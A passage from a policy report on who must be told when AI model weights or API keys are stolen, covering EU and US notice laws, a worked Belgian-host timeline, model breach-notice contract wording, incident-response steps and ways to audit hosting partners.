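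Incident reporting in Illinois probably starts on 1 January 2028, but published accounts disagree, so a developer should confirm the date in the statute. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) applies that date only to disclosure statements and a ban on false statements, and gives 1 January 2028 for incident reporting. The second account is more detailed and fits *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), which reports that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

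### The proposed Pentagon reporting bills

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. Unlike the state laws, the bill could apply directly to a host. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would cover a company that has or seeks Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if the company either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years or uses a model from a company that did. A cloud platform that sells another developer's model to the Pentagon could qualify under the second option.

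The bill would require covered companies to report known or suspected material incidents, such as theft of weights, with each bid and to recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report any development that presents an acute national security risk. The theft of a frontier model's weights probably qualifies as an acute risk, but a contractor could argue that the theft of an older model can wait for the next regular report. The Defense Department would write the detailed regulations within 180 days of enactment and could settle this by naming the models whose theft counts as an acute risk.

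According to Small Wars Journal, a related Senate bill, S. 4656, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting security breaches and would require companies to report theft of model weights. The bill's text on GovInfo covers contracts for hosting, fine-tuning and evaluation. The duty would apply to whoever develops a frontier model or provides it to the Pentagon under such a contract. A host that contracts directly with the Pentagon could be included, but a cloud company that only supplies that host probably would not be.

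S. 5601 was in the Senate Armed Services Committee in October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Both bills would extend the reporting requirement to some hosts, but the reports would still go to the Pentagon, so a host could comply with either bill without telling the developer.

### General laws that make a partner warn someone

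The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to the rule a developer would want. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor that discovers a personal-data breach must tell the controller without undue delay, even if it thinks the breach is minor.

A host that runs a model for a bank is normally the bank's processor, so it must warn the bank about stolen prompts. It isn't normally the developer's processor, because on many platforms the developer never sees the prompts. The developer could argue that the weights themselves contain personal data and that the host stores them on its behalf. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, gives this argument some support. It concludes that a model trained on personal data is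 not always anonymous, and that whether it is anonymous depends on how likely someone is to extract personal data from it. But making this argument would mean conceding that the model contains personal data, which brings other duties, so the developer may prefer a contract that requires the host to warn it.

NIS2 requires the quickest European warnings, and they go to the authorities. A theft of weights from a cloud host would very probably count as a "significant" incident, so the national authority would get a warning within 24 hours. A 2024 regulation defines the term for cloud services to include suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of data they store or process. It also includes incidents that could lead to the theft of the company's own trade secrets, but a developer's weights are usually the developer's secret and not the host's.

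The directive also requires companies to notify the recipients of their services, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to affect those services. That wording fits an outage much better than the copying of a model, which leaves the service working as before. It is also unclear whether the developer counts as a recipient. A developer that rents a host's machines is a customer, but one that provides a model for the host to sell is closer to a supplier.

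DORA sets deadlines for banks and other financial companies, which depend on their technology suppliers for facts about an incident. It therefore requires their contracts to make suppliers help during an incident. If the service supports an important function, the contract must also include reporting duties for the supplier. A law can use such contracts to secure notice from partners without regulating each one directly. None of the AI laws in the table requires developers to get the same commitments from hosts.

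The American bank rule binds the service provider directly. The provider must tell each affected bank as soon as possible, and the bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. But the provider's duty applies only when a disruption lasts at least four hours, so a thief who copies a model or a bank's prompts without slowing the service doesn't trigger it. Legislators could borrow the rule's structure for AI, but they would need a trigger based on unauthorised access.

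Under the Pentagon's clause, a subcontractor reports an incident directly to the Defense Department and gives the report's number to the company above it in the contracting chain as soon as practicable. The arrangement is clever because the subcontractor can alert that company without having to reveal details. The clause covers protected defence information, which usually doesn't include a commercial developer's weights.

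FedRAMP's one-hour notices go to the government, so a developer whose model runs on an authorised platform gets one only if the platform chooses to send it. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products such as apps and network equipment, but not most pure hosting services. If an intruder gets in through a flaw in commercial software, the software's maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting the flaw. The maker must also inform affected users, so a host that uses the software might get its first warning that way.

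CIRCIA could eventually apply to many hosts and developers. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations across 16 sectors, including information technology. A breach at an outside supplier can be reportable, because a significant third-party compromise can make an incident substantial, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). CISA missed its September publication target and sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then nobody has a duty under it, and its final scope could change.

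General law gives a developer some help, mostly when personal data is involved or the developer is clearly the host's customer. When a model is stolen, the host may have to warn its national authority, a bank and several government agencies within days, but the model's owner has no equivalent right to be told.

### When a developer becomes aware

Several deadlines start when a company becomes "aware" of a breach. A partner that suffers a breach may know about it for days before the developer does. The European Data Protection Board addresses the same problem for controllers and processors in its Guidelines 9/2022.

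Under the guidelines, a controller is aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If the breach happened at a processor, the controller is in principle aware once the processor has told it. A controller that receives a vague first report may investigate briefly before its 72 hours begin, but it must do so promptly.

In an earlier draft of this guidance, from 2017, the controller's 72 hours began when the processor became aware of the breach. Controllers had a strong reason to demand quick warnings, since a slow processor could use up that time. They were also responsible for reporting something they had no means of knowing. The present rule is fairer to the controller, but it allows a slow processor to delay notice to the authority without the controller missing a deadline. The processor must still act without undue delay, though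 nobody has defined that as a fixed number of hours.

The Notion breach shows how a vague warning affects when the 72-hour deadline starts. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about an incident that seemed to involve only synthetic test data. On 6 November, it said the incident might involve real customer data. A controller in Notion's place could reasonably say that its 72 hours began on 6 November and ended on 9 November. Its argument would be weaker if it had asked no questions in the four days after the first message.

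Longer chains add delay. Suppose a cloud supplier takes two days to tell a host, the host takes two days to tell the software company it serves, and that company takes two days to tell the hospital whose patients are affected. The hospital's 72 hours then start six days after the supplier discovered the breach. Each company could say that two days was a reasonable time to check the facts.

The guidelines apply to personal data and don't settle what "aware" means in the AI Act or its code, but they are the closest official guidance. On the same reasoning, a developer's five days would start when the host tells it about the intruder, not when the host finds the intruder. However, the code's standard of reasonable suspicion could make the five days start earlier. If a host reports that an intruder reached the storage system holding the weights, the developer should probably count from that message,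 even if the host hasn't yet checked which files the intruder opened.

A developer can also become aware without hearing from the host. It may find its model on a public website, as Mistral did, or notice that someone has opened one of its decoy files. Such a developer would struggle to argue that its notice deadline runs only from the host's formal letter.

### Distributors and fine-tuning firms under the EU AI Act

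Some resellers and hosts may be "distributors" under the AI Act, which would give them duties of their own. Article 3 defines a distributor as a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available on the EU market. This definition covers only systems, although the same article's definition of making something "available on the market" covers both systems and models. A model alone isn't a system, because it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. A company that resells a finished recruitment tool fits the definition of a distributor well, but one that resells plain API access to a model fits it poorly.

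Some hosts fall in between. A cloud platform may offer a chat page where customers can try the model, which looks much more like a system. But Article 24 imposes duties only on distributors of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. If such a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the distributor must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. This is a rare case of an AI law requiring a partner to inform the company whose product it sells. However, the duty doesn't apply yet, and the theft of a copy doesn't usually make the original system more dangerous to its users.

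A firm that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know how much computing power that training used and the original has systemic risk, it can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead.

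Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't come close. A common estimate of training effort multiplies six operations by the number of weights and by the number of tokens in the training examples. Suppose the firm tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens from a client:

6 × 100 billion × 100 million = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 55,000 times as much. To reach it, the firm would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is more like building a new model than adapting one. A firm that passed that threshold with a systemic-risk model would have its own duties under Article 55, including reporting incidents to the AI Office.

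Below that line, the developer remains the model's only provider. The code treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model, so if someone steals a complete tuned copy from the firm, the developer probably still has to report it as an exfiltration. The firm has no such duty, even though it knows about the theft.

The firm also becomes a provider, in this case of an AI system, if it builds the tuned model into a product and sells that product under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the firm will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for the most serious ones. These duties don't apply yet either, and they cover harm that the system causes, not theft of its weights.

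### A theft at a Belgian host

Suppose a Belgian cloud company hosts a closed model with systemic risk for an American developer that has signed the code. A French bank, one of the host's customers, uses the model to answer letters from its own customers, an activity the bank classes as important. An intruder copies the weights and a store of the bank's prompts, which contain names and account details. The host's security team confirms both thefts at 9:00 on a Monday, which is hour 0.

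The host tells the bank at hour 10, and the bank classifies the incident as major at hour 20. The host's contract with the developer requires notice "promptly", and the host tells the developer at hour 48. The table assumes that each company reports at the last permitted moment.

| Hour | Who tells whom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Host tells the bank about the prompts | GDPR, without undue delay; the hour is assumed |
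| 24 | Host sends a first warning to Belgium's cybersecurity authority | NIS2 |
| 24 | Bank sends an initial notice to its financial supervisor | DORA, 4 hours after classification |
| 48 | Host tells the developer about the weights | Contract; the hour is assumed |
| 72 | Host sends the Belgian authority a fuller notice | NIS2 |
| 82 | Bank notifies its data-protection authority | GDPR, 72 hours after the host's warning |
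| 96 | Bank sends its supervisor an intermediate report | DORA, 72 hours after the initial notice |
| 120 | Developer notifies data-protection authorities | GDPR, only if the weights contain personal data and people are at risk |
| 168 | Developer notifies the AI Office | Code of Practice, 5 days after the host's warning |

Some notices have no fixed deadline. The bank must tell the affected customers without undue delay if the theft puts them at high risk, which is likely if a criminal could use the account details for fraud. The host may also have to warn other customers. The host and the bank must submit final reports about a month later, and the developer updates the AI Office every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

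The entry at hour 120 could mean several notices. Under the Board's guidelines, a controller with no establishment in the EU has to notify the authority in each member state where affected people live, rather than one lead authority. An American developer whose Irish office is responsible for the data could be in a simpler position.

Most of the American rules in the table of laws don't require notice in this case. California requires it only if someone has died or been injured, or if another of its kinds of critical incident has occurred. New York's and Illinois's duties haven't started, the rule under CIRCIA isn't final and S. 5601 is only a bill. The Pentagon's clause and FedRAMP would apply only if the intruder had reached information or systems that they protect. The American bank rule doesn't apply because the bank is French and the service was never interrupted. If the developer is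 listed on an American stock exchange, it has to decide whether losing the model is material to investors, and the loss of a frontier model probably is.

A pending change to EU law would move the deadline for the bank's notice from hour 82 to hour 106. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the EU's member states, agreed to seek a 96-hour deadline for personal-data breaches and to require notice to authorities only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so companies should still plan for 72 hours. The Council also wants each country to have a single entry point for incident reports under different EU laws, which would reduce paperwork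 for the host and the bank but would not give the developer a notice.

The host's decision to warn the developer at hour 48 affects the AI Office more than anyone else in the list. If the host had warned the developer at hour 4, the report to the AI Office would have been due at hour 124, almost two days earlier. If the host had waited 13 days, as long as it took Notion to learn after the second Fireworks intrusion that real data might be involved, the report would have been due 18 days after the discovery. That delay might have broken the host's promise to act "promptly", but neither company would have missed a statutory deadline for telling the developer or the AI Office about the stolen weights.

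## Writing the breach-notice clause

A developer that wants its partners to report stolen weights or keys usually has to require this in its contracts. A promise to give notice "promptly" leaves the partner to decide what needs reporting and how long it can wait. The two companies should settle those points before a breach, while neither has reason to fear a legal claim from the other. The deadlines and wording suggested below are judgements based on the recorded breaches and on rules in other sectors.

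### When the duty starts

Suspicion of a breach is a better trigger for notice than confirmation. Waiting for confirmation lets a partner send an accurate account, but it may take weeks, and after a theft of model weights confirmation may never come. Hugging Face acted on a suspicion in 2024, when it thought an outsider might have read secrets stored on Spaces, its service for hosting demonstrations. SC Media reports that the company revoked the access tokens among those secrets and emailed the affected users before it told the public.

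The clause has to limit what counts as suspicion, because every company on the internet sees failed logins and automated scans all day. It can list the events that always count:

- someone uses a key from an unfamiliar network or in an unusual way
- an intruder reaches a machine or account that can read weights or keys, even without any sign of copying
- outbound traffic rises without explanation, or logs stop arriving
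- a supplier, customer or security company warns the partner of a breach
- a fault sends data to the wrong recipient

The list should also include misuse of the partner's own credentials, because customers may be unable to detect it. According to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, Uber had set alerts for unauthorised access to its environment at Fireworks, but they did not go off because the intruders used Fireworks' internal credentials.

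The notice period should start when anyone on the partner's staff first suspects one of these events. If it started only when a manager or lawyer accepted the suspicion, the partner could extend it by delaying that decision. A partner could also avoid suspecting anything by leaving its alarms unread, so the period should start no later than four hours after a listed alarm goes off. A ten-person reseller can't have someone on duty every night, but its software can suspend the key and alert the developer automatically.

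### What each hour of delay costs

The right deadline depends on what the thief has taken. Losses from a stolen key grow every hour until somebody revokes it. The table uses two rates of loss that Google and Mandiant report. Some incidents cost $100,000 a day, and the fastest theft they describe cost nearly $1 million in under eight hours. The table assumes that abuse continues at a steady rate from discovery and that the developer revokes the key as soon as the alert arrives.

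| Delay before the alert | Loss at $100,000 a day | Loss at the pace of the fastest theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,200 | $125,000 |
| 24 hours | $100,000 | About $1 million, all of it in the first eight hours |
| 72 hours | $300,000 | About $1 million, all of it in the first eight hours |

The loss is the hourly cost multiplied by the sum of the partner's delay and the developer's delay. If the partner takes an hour to send an alert and the developer takes six hours to act on it, the developer's share of the loss is $25,000 at the slower pace, six times the partner's. A short deadline for the partner is therefore of little use unless the developer has one too.

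In two cases that Wiz traced, the thieves waited, and heavy use began only on the fourth and seventh days. Infobae reports that the bursts in those cases came to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours and 1.7 million in 13 hours. Warnings within 72 hours of the thefts would probably have prevented both bursts. Even a very late warning can help. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes access tokens that were stolen in May and used weeks later, apparently by different groups.

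But the partner can't tell on the first day whether the thief is patient, so the deadline has to be short enough to protect against an impatient one. Even OpenCode's next-day warning came after some users had run up four-figure charges, according to a security executive quoted by Global Security Mag. Removing the intruder doesn't stop the charges. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the hosting platform Railway evicted its intruder a day after the break-in, but the abuse of its customers' AI keys still reached an estimated $740,000.

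A hard spending cap limits the loss from a late notice. If a key can spend only $500 a day, a 24-hour delay costs at most $500, so the developer can reasonably allow the partner a day to give notice. The longer deadline also gives partners a reason to accept caps.

### What notice can do about stolen weights

An attacker can steal model weights within minutes if the host doesn't limit outbound traffic. An alert after one hour would then be too late to prevent the theft, as would an alert after 72 hours. The one-hour alert is still useful for three other things.

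The first is tracing the copy. The receiving server may still hold the files, and its owner or the police may be able to shut it down. Cursor had its attacker's server taken down, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). Further copies may still exist, and the server's records may show where they went, but such records often expire after days or weeks.

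An alert also lets the developer warn other hosts that use the same software or supplier. Sharing information helped in October 2026, when attackers used credentials from Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter its customers' cloud accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) dates the activity to 14–26 October. The security company Sentra noticed it at several of its customers, recognised that the attack came through a common supplier, and told Wiz, which then investigated. A customer looking only at its own account might have seen only a routine supplier login.

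Finally, the developer can prevent a second theft by withholding the next model, or tuned versions of the current one, until the host has closed the route the thief used.

If the host does limit outbound traffic, early notice may stop the first theft too. Suppose the cap makes copying a model take 30 days and the host notices the thief on the first day. The thief has about 0.1% of the file after one hour, about 3% after 24 hours and 10% after 72 hours. Each of these notice deadlines leaves time to interrupt the copying, although the host may well notice the thief much later.

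These differences suggest the following deadlines for the first alert:

| What the partner suspects | First alert within | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider has a working key | 1 hour, or 24 hours if a hard cap keeps the loss below $1,000 a day | The loss grows every hour |
| Someone may be copying weights now | 1 hour | The companies may be able to stop the transfer |
| An intruder has reached weights that are dangerous without safeguards | 1 hour | The same attacker may be inside other hosts |
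| An intruder has reached other weights, prompts or training data | 24 hours | Tracing and warnings matter more than minutes |

A one-hour deadline for the first alert is demanding, but cloud providers that serve the US government already accept one for suspected incidents. The deadline is realistic only because the first alert contains so little information.

### What to send, and to whom

The partner should be able to dictate the first alert over the telephone in two minutes. The alert needs to give an incident number, the time of discovery, which keys, models or accounts may be at risk, whether the intruder may still have access, and a contact to call. The partner may answer "unknown" for any item except the incident number and the contact.

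Later reports should list each model, key and dataset as affected, checked and apparently unaffected, or not yet checked. A customer who reads only that there is "no evidence" of access can't tell whether investigators searched the logs and found nothing or hadn't searched them yet. When Fireworks first told Notion that the breach seemed to involve only synthetic test data, it would have helped Notion to know whether anyone had checked the real data.

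The fuller report, after 72 hours, should explain how the intruder got in, as far as the partner knows, and list the network addresses the intruder used so that other companies can search for them. It should also identify the affected keys and the hours when each was exposed, because customers may need these details to recover their money. iTnews reports that after the Railway breach, AWS and Google began refunding victims, OpenAI reviewed claims one at a time, and OpenRouter enforced a no-refund policy.

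The partner should hand over affected records as it finds them, because until then the developer may not know whom to warn, as OpenAI found with Mixpanel. It shouldn't wait for the final report, which may never come. Infobae reported that Zeabur, another platform that intruders breached in October, announced it would close because of the incident. If the developer already has the logs, it can continue investigating without the partner.

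The partner should send all of this to a named emergency contact at the developer who answers at any hour. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes hackers who began charging AI usage to a start-up founder at 11 p.m. on a Friday. He found about 50 emails about the charges the next morning. The partner should also send the alert outside its normal email and chat systems, because the intruder may be reading them. If other developers issued the stolen keys, the partner has to alert them as well.

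Mint also reports that attacks were starting to overwhelm the firms that investigate breaches. A partner may have to wait days for outside investigators, so the contract shouldn't let it postpone the alert until they arrive.

### Three companies and nine days

If a cloud supplier has 72 hours to warn a host, the host has 72 hours to warn a reseller, and the reseller has 72 hours to warn the developer, the developer could wait nine days to hear of a breach even if every company meets its deadline. A stolen key that costs $100,000 a day would cost $900,000 in that time. Deadlines of 24 hours would cut the wait to three days and the loss to $300,000, and one-hour deadlines would cut them to three hours and $12,500.

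To avoid this, the contract can require a company that receives an alert to forward it within an hour and check it afterwards. Then, even if a supplier takes its full 72 hours, the developer hears within 74 hours.

Direct notice from the supplier to the developer is faster still, but the supplier may not know which developer's model is on its machines, and the host may not want to say. The host can give the supplier an emergency address that automatically forwards messages to the developer. The Pentagon's method of passing an incident number up the chain would also work for a subcontractor that has to keep the details confidential.

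If the supplier won't change its standard terms, the host has to subscribe to whatever security alerts the supplier offers, forward them automatically, and watch its own accounts for signs of intrusion.

### Model wording

The wording below is for a contract that defines "Weights" and "Keys" and lists the alarms the clause covers. A lawyer should adapt it to the contract's governing law.

> 1. An Incident is any event in which a person or program without permission may have obtained, read, changed or used the Weights, a Key, or a system that can read or use either. Misuse of the Partner's own credentials and disclosure by mistake are Incidents. A failed login or blocked scan alone is not an Incident.
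>
> 2. The time limits in paragraphs 3 and 4 run from when any member of the Partner's staff first suspects an Incident, or from four hours after a listed alarm, whichever comes first. The Partner must not wait for confirmation.
>
> 3. *First alert.* The Partner must telephone the Developer's emergency contact and send a written alert within the number of hours set in the schedule. The alert must give an incident number, the time of discovery, the Weights and Keys that may be at risk, whether the intruder may still have access, and a contact who can answer questions at any hour. The Partner may state that a fact is unknown.
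>
> 4. *Fuller report.* Within 72 hours, the Partner must describe what it knows about the course of the Incident and the steps it has taken. It must list every copy of the Weights and every Key as affected, checked and apparently unaffected, or not yet checked, and supply the relevant logs.
>
> 5. The Partner must update the report at least weekly, and must correct any earlier statement within 24 hours of learning that it was wrong.
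>
> 6. *Final account.* Within 30 days of ending the intruder's access, the Partner must explain the cause, complete the list and describe what it has changed. If the investigation is still running, the Partner must explain what remains and give a new date.
>
> 7. The Partner must impose these duties on every company whose machines store or can read the Weights or Keys. It must forward any alert from such a company to the Developer within one hour of receiving it.
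>
> 8. A first alert is not an admission of fault. The Developer may use it only to limit harm, investigate the Incident and meet legal duties, and may not penalise the Partner for a mistaken alert sent in good faith. The Partner remains liable for the Incident itself.
>
> 9. The Developer must acknowledge the alert within one hour. If the Partner asks the Developer to revoke a Key that the Developer issued, the Developer bears any charges on that Key from one hour after the request.

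The schedule is the table of first-alert deadlines. A large developer is likely to resist clause 9, but it is reasonable for the issuer to pay for its own delay because only the issuer can revoke a key.

### The Fireworks dates under three deadlines

Fireworks discovered its two intrusions on 6 and 24 October 2026. The table shows when each deadline would have required a warning, but the times are approximate because the exact hours of discovery aren't public.

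| Discovery | Warning due after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | Actual first warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 6 October | 7 October | 9 October | Uber, 9 October |
| 24 October | 24 October | 25 October | 27 October | Notion, 2 November, if this intrusion exposed its data |

A one-hour notice deadline might have prevented the theft of Uber's data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) cites Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, which dates the access to 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials and began containing it. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, so Uber could have closed it on the evening of 6 October if it had been warned within the hour. Uber has since notified 149,346 people. A warning after 24 hours could have arrived just before or just after the theft. A 72-hour deadline would have changed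 nothing, because Fireworks' actual warning came after three days.

However, Fireworks may not have known on 6 October which customers its misused credentials could reach. It has more than 10,000, according to Greig, so a warning within the hour might have had to go to many the breach did not affect. Northflank later gave that kind of broad warning when it told its customers to assume the worst.

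Notion would have heard about the breach six to nine days earlier if the second intrusion exposed its transcripts, and 24 to 27 days earlier if the first did. Nobody has published when the thief copied the transcripts. If it was before Fireworks noticed anything, no notice deadline would have prevented the theft, although Notion's users could have changed any passwords in their chats sooner. If it was during the second intrusion, a broad warning on 6 October might have led Notion to remove its files in time.

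Cursor is the hardest case, because the date the attacker took its key isn't public. If the first intrusion exposed the key, a 72-hour deadline would have given Cursor 20 days before the tampered extension appeared on 29 October, but only two days if the second did. Revoking the key would have stopped further copying from the storage area, but it wouldn't have disabled the credentials inside files the attacker already had. To prevent the malware, Cursor would also have had to find and replace the stolen credential that could publish extensions in time.

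If the intruders at Fireworks had already copied the incomplete models they reached, the models' owners could not have got those copies back. With a warning, the owners could only have watched for the copies and moved their remaining work elsewhere.

### Objections to short deadlines

Early notices are often wrong and can mislead the people who rely on them. Notion's first warning from Fireworks was wrong, but Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there the next morning, which was also the right response to the true facts. The EU's cybersecurity directive calls for a brief warning before the fuller notice because the first facts will be incomplete. Early errors do the most harm when they falsely reassure, so the first alert shouldn't declare anything safe.

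False alarms are a more serious problem. In 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's data-protection regulator complained of over-reporting. Its breach line took about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third were about incidents that nobody had to report. A developer with 50 partners that each send one alert a week would get about seven a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

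Still, a fair number of false alarms is worth accepting. Suppose only one suspected key theft in ten is real, and a real one costs $100,000 a day. Giving notice after 24 hours instead of one adds about $96,000 to the loss from a real theft, or $9,600 per suspicion on average. Checking an alert and replacing a key should cost much less than that. The same calculation doesn't justify an urgent telephone call about a key with a $500 cap. The companies can review the list of triggers every six months and remove those that have never uncovered anything.

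Lawyers often advise a breached company to write down as little as possible, because what it writes can be used against it in court. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it. A partner that expects its first alert to become evidence will send it late and fill it with qualifications.

Other sectors deal with this by protecting the act of reporting. Under the EU directive, notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA, the American reporting law for critical infrastructure, keeps the reports it requires out of court, though companies remain answerable for the underlying events. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Clause 8 is based on the same idea, but a contract binds only the companies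 that sign it, so a regulator or an injured customer may still obtain the alert. The alert should therefore contain facts and leave out opinions about blame.

The last worry is that disclosure helps attackers. An intruder who learns of the discovery may copy faster or erase the logs, and other criminals may try the same flaw before anyone has fixed it. These are good reasons to delay a public announcement, and American securities rules allow a listed company to do so if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety. But they hardly justify keeping the developer uninformed, since a phone call to one emergency contact reveals little to the intruder. The developer and partner can then agree to watch the intruder for a few hours before acting, though they shouldn't wait while someone is abusing a key or copying weights.

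### The developer's first day

The developer should choose in advance one person on each shift who may carry out the first two steps below without asking anyone's permission.

1. *Cut the keys.* The developer revokes every key that the alert names and ends open sessions. It also looks for keys and accounts that the intruder may have created. If a hospital or another critical customer depends on a key, the developer issues a replacement before it revokes the old one.

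2. *Freeze transfers.* No new weights, updates or tuned versions go to the partner, and the developer's key service stops releasing decryption keys to new machines. Data flowing to the partner should stop as well, as Uber's did after the warning from Fireworks.

3. *Preserve the logs.* Both companies copy the logs and the contents of affected machines before anyone wipes or rebuilds them. They should also suspend automatic deletion and ask cloud suppliers to do the same. Before deleting files at the partner to limit further theft, as Notion did, a company should keep a protected copy, because it will need to know what the thief could read.

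4. *List the affected copies.* The developer uses the inventory to mark every copy of the weights as affected, apparently safe or unchecked, including backups and checkpoints. It does the same for datasets and searches them for passwords and keys like those in Cursor's session records.

5. *Warn customers and other hosts.* The first message should tell them what to do at once, such as replacing a key, even if the cause is still unknown. The developer sends other hosts the intruder's network addresses and any known flaw so that they can check their own machines. It also records when it received the alert, because its own deadlines for reporting to authorities may run from that moment.

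## Checking that a partner complies

A contract can require a host to encrypt model weights, cap outbound traffic and report a breach within an hour, but the developer must check to know whether the host complies. The table lists seven ways to check, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it proves | How long the result holds | How an insecure partner could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the partner will state in writing | The day someone fills it in | The answers describe the policy and not the practice |
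| Certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001 | An outside body found a working system for managing security | Up to three years, with yearly checks | The certificate leaves out the machines that hold the weights |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The listed controls worked over several past months | Until the end of the period examined | The list omits the controls that matter for weights |
| On-site audit | The sampled machines, locks and records were in order | The day of the visit, or longer for things that change slowly | The partner tidies up first, or the fault lies outside the sample |
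| Commissioned attack test | One team failed to get in within a limited time | Until the systems change | The agreed scope excludes the weakest route |
| Continuous log sharing | What happened on the machines that send logs | As long as complete logs arrive | A copy sits on a machine that sends none |
| Remote attestation | Which software a machine started, and on what kind of chip | Until someone exploits a flaw in that software | A second copy exists on an ordinary server |

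The order is only rough, because the methods check different things. Remote attestation is the hardest method to cheat when checking software, but it does not cover staff vetting, which an auditor can check by reading personnel records.

### Questionnaires, certificates and reports

Self-assessments can be badly wrong. In 2021 MORSECORP, an American defence contractor, scored its own compliance with the Pentagon's 110 requirements at 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant put the score at −142 the following year, according to the company's 2025 settlement with the US Justice Department. A developer learns more from a questionnaire that asks for evidence. A partner that doesn't limit outbound traffic can easily claim that it does, but would find it harder to supply the cap in megabits and last month's traffic graph.

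An outside assessment is better evidence, but it goes out of date quickly. The American retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment-card standard in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began copying some 40 million card numbers from its tills.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain a complete list of models and compare it with training logs and deployment systems before choosing any to examine. The same comparison would work well at a host, because an auditor who samples only from the host's own inventory will miss any copy it omits. The auditor might find such a copy by checking storage records or a cloud bill.

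### Visits, attack tests and logs

On-site auditors can inspect only a sample, and a small sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose 20 of a host's 1,000 servers have a setting that lets weights out. An auditor who checks 25 servers at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 140. Software can check all 1,000, so auditors should spend their visits on what software can't check, such as who can open a server cabinet and whether staff really read the approvals they sign.

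A commissioned attack test shows whether the controls work together, but testers have far less time than serious attackers. Four people working for three weeks put in 12 person-weeks. The crime syndicate in RAND's SL3 class has ten people for several months, or about 170 person-weeks if "several" means four, and a state agency at SL4 has about 5,200. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that the partner is secure against SL2 attackers, but weak evidence that it is secure against stronger ones. The developer can partly make up for the short time by giving the testers an ordinary employee's login at the start and seeing how close they get to the weights. The test should also cover the partner's cloud supplier if the supplier permits it, since one of the Fireworks intruders got in that way.

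Log sharing lets the developer check compliance between visits. The developer can compare the partner's logs with records the partner doesn't control. For example, if the developer's key service released decryption keys to 43 machines last month but only 40 machines sent logs, the partner should account for the other three. The developer can also occasionally open a decoy file and check whether the access appears in the logs.

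### Remote attestation, step by step

Confidential computing, which keeps weights in protected memory, relies on remote attestation before a host's machine can decrypt them.

1. *The machine measures its software.* As the protected region of memory starts up, the hardware calculates a short number from the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software produces a different number.
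2. *The chip signs the measurement.* It uses a key that a certificate from the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed report includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
3. *The developer compares.* It checks the signature and looks for the measurement on its list of approved values, which it calculated earlier from software it had reviewed.
4. *The developer releases the key.* If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected region can read. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.

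A server for large models has both a main processor and AI chips, and the developer needs evidence from both. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of protected machines, combines the two kinds of evidence in one report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in Nvidia's version, the AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the chain of evidence is verified.

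The measurement describes the software at launch. It stays the same if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved program, so a repeat check may still pass. Every software update also needs a new approved measurement. A host that updates weekly will press the developer to approve each version quickly, and a developer that approves versions without reviewing them gets little assurance from the check. Attestation also can't reveal whether someone made a decrypted copy before the host started using attestation.

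Outsiders also have to trust part of the hardware without being able to check it fully. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's protected mode, found that the company discloses too little for others to judge whether the mode would withstand various attacks.

### Attacks on the hardware

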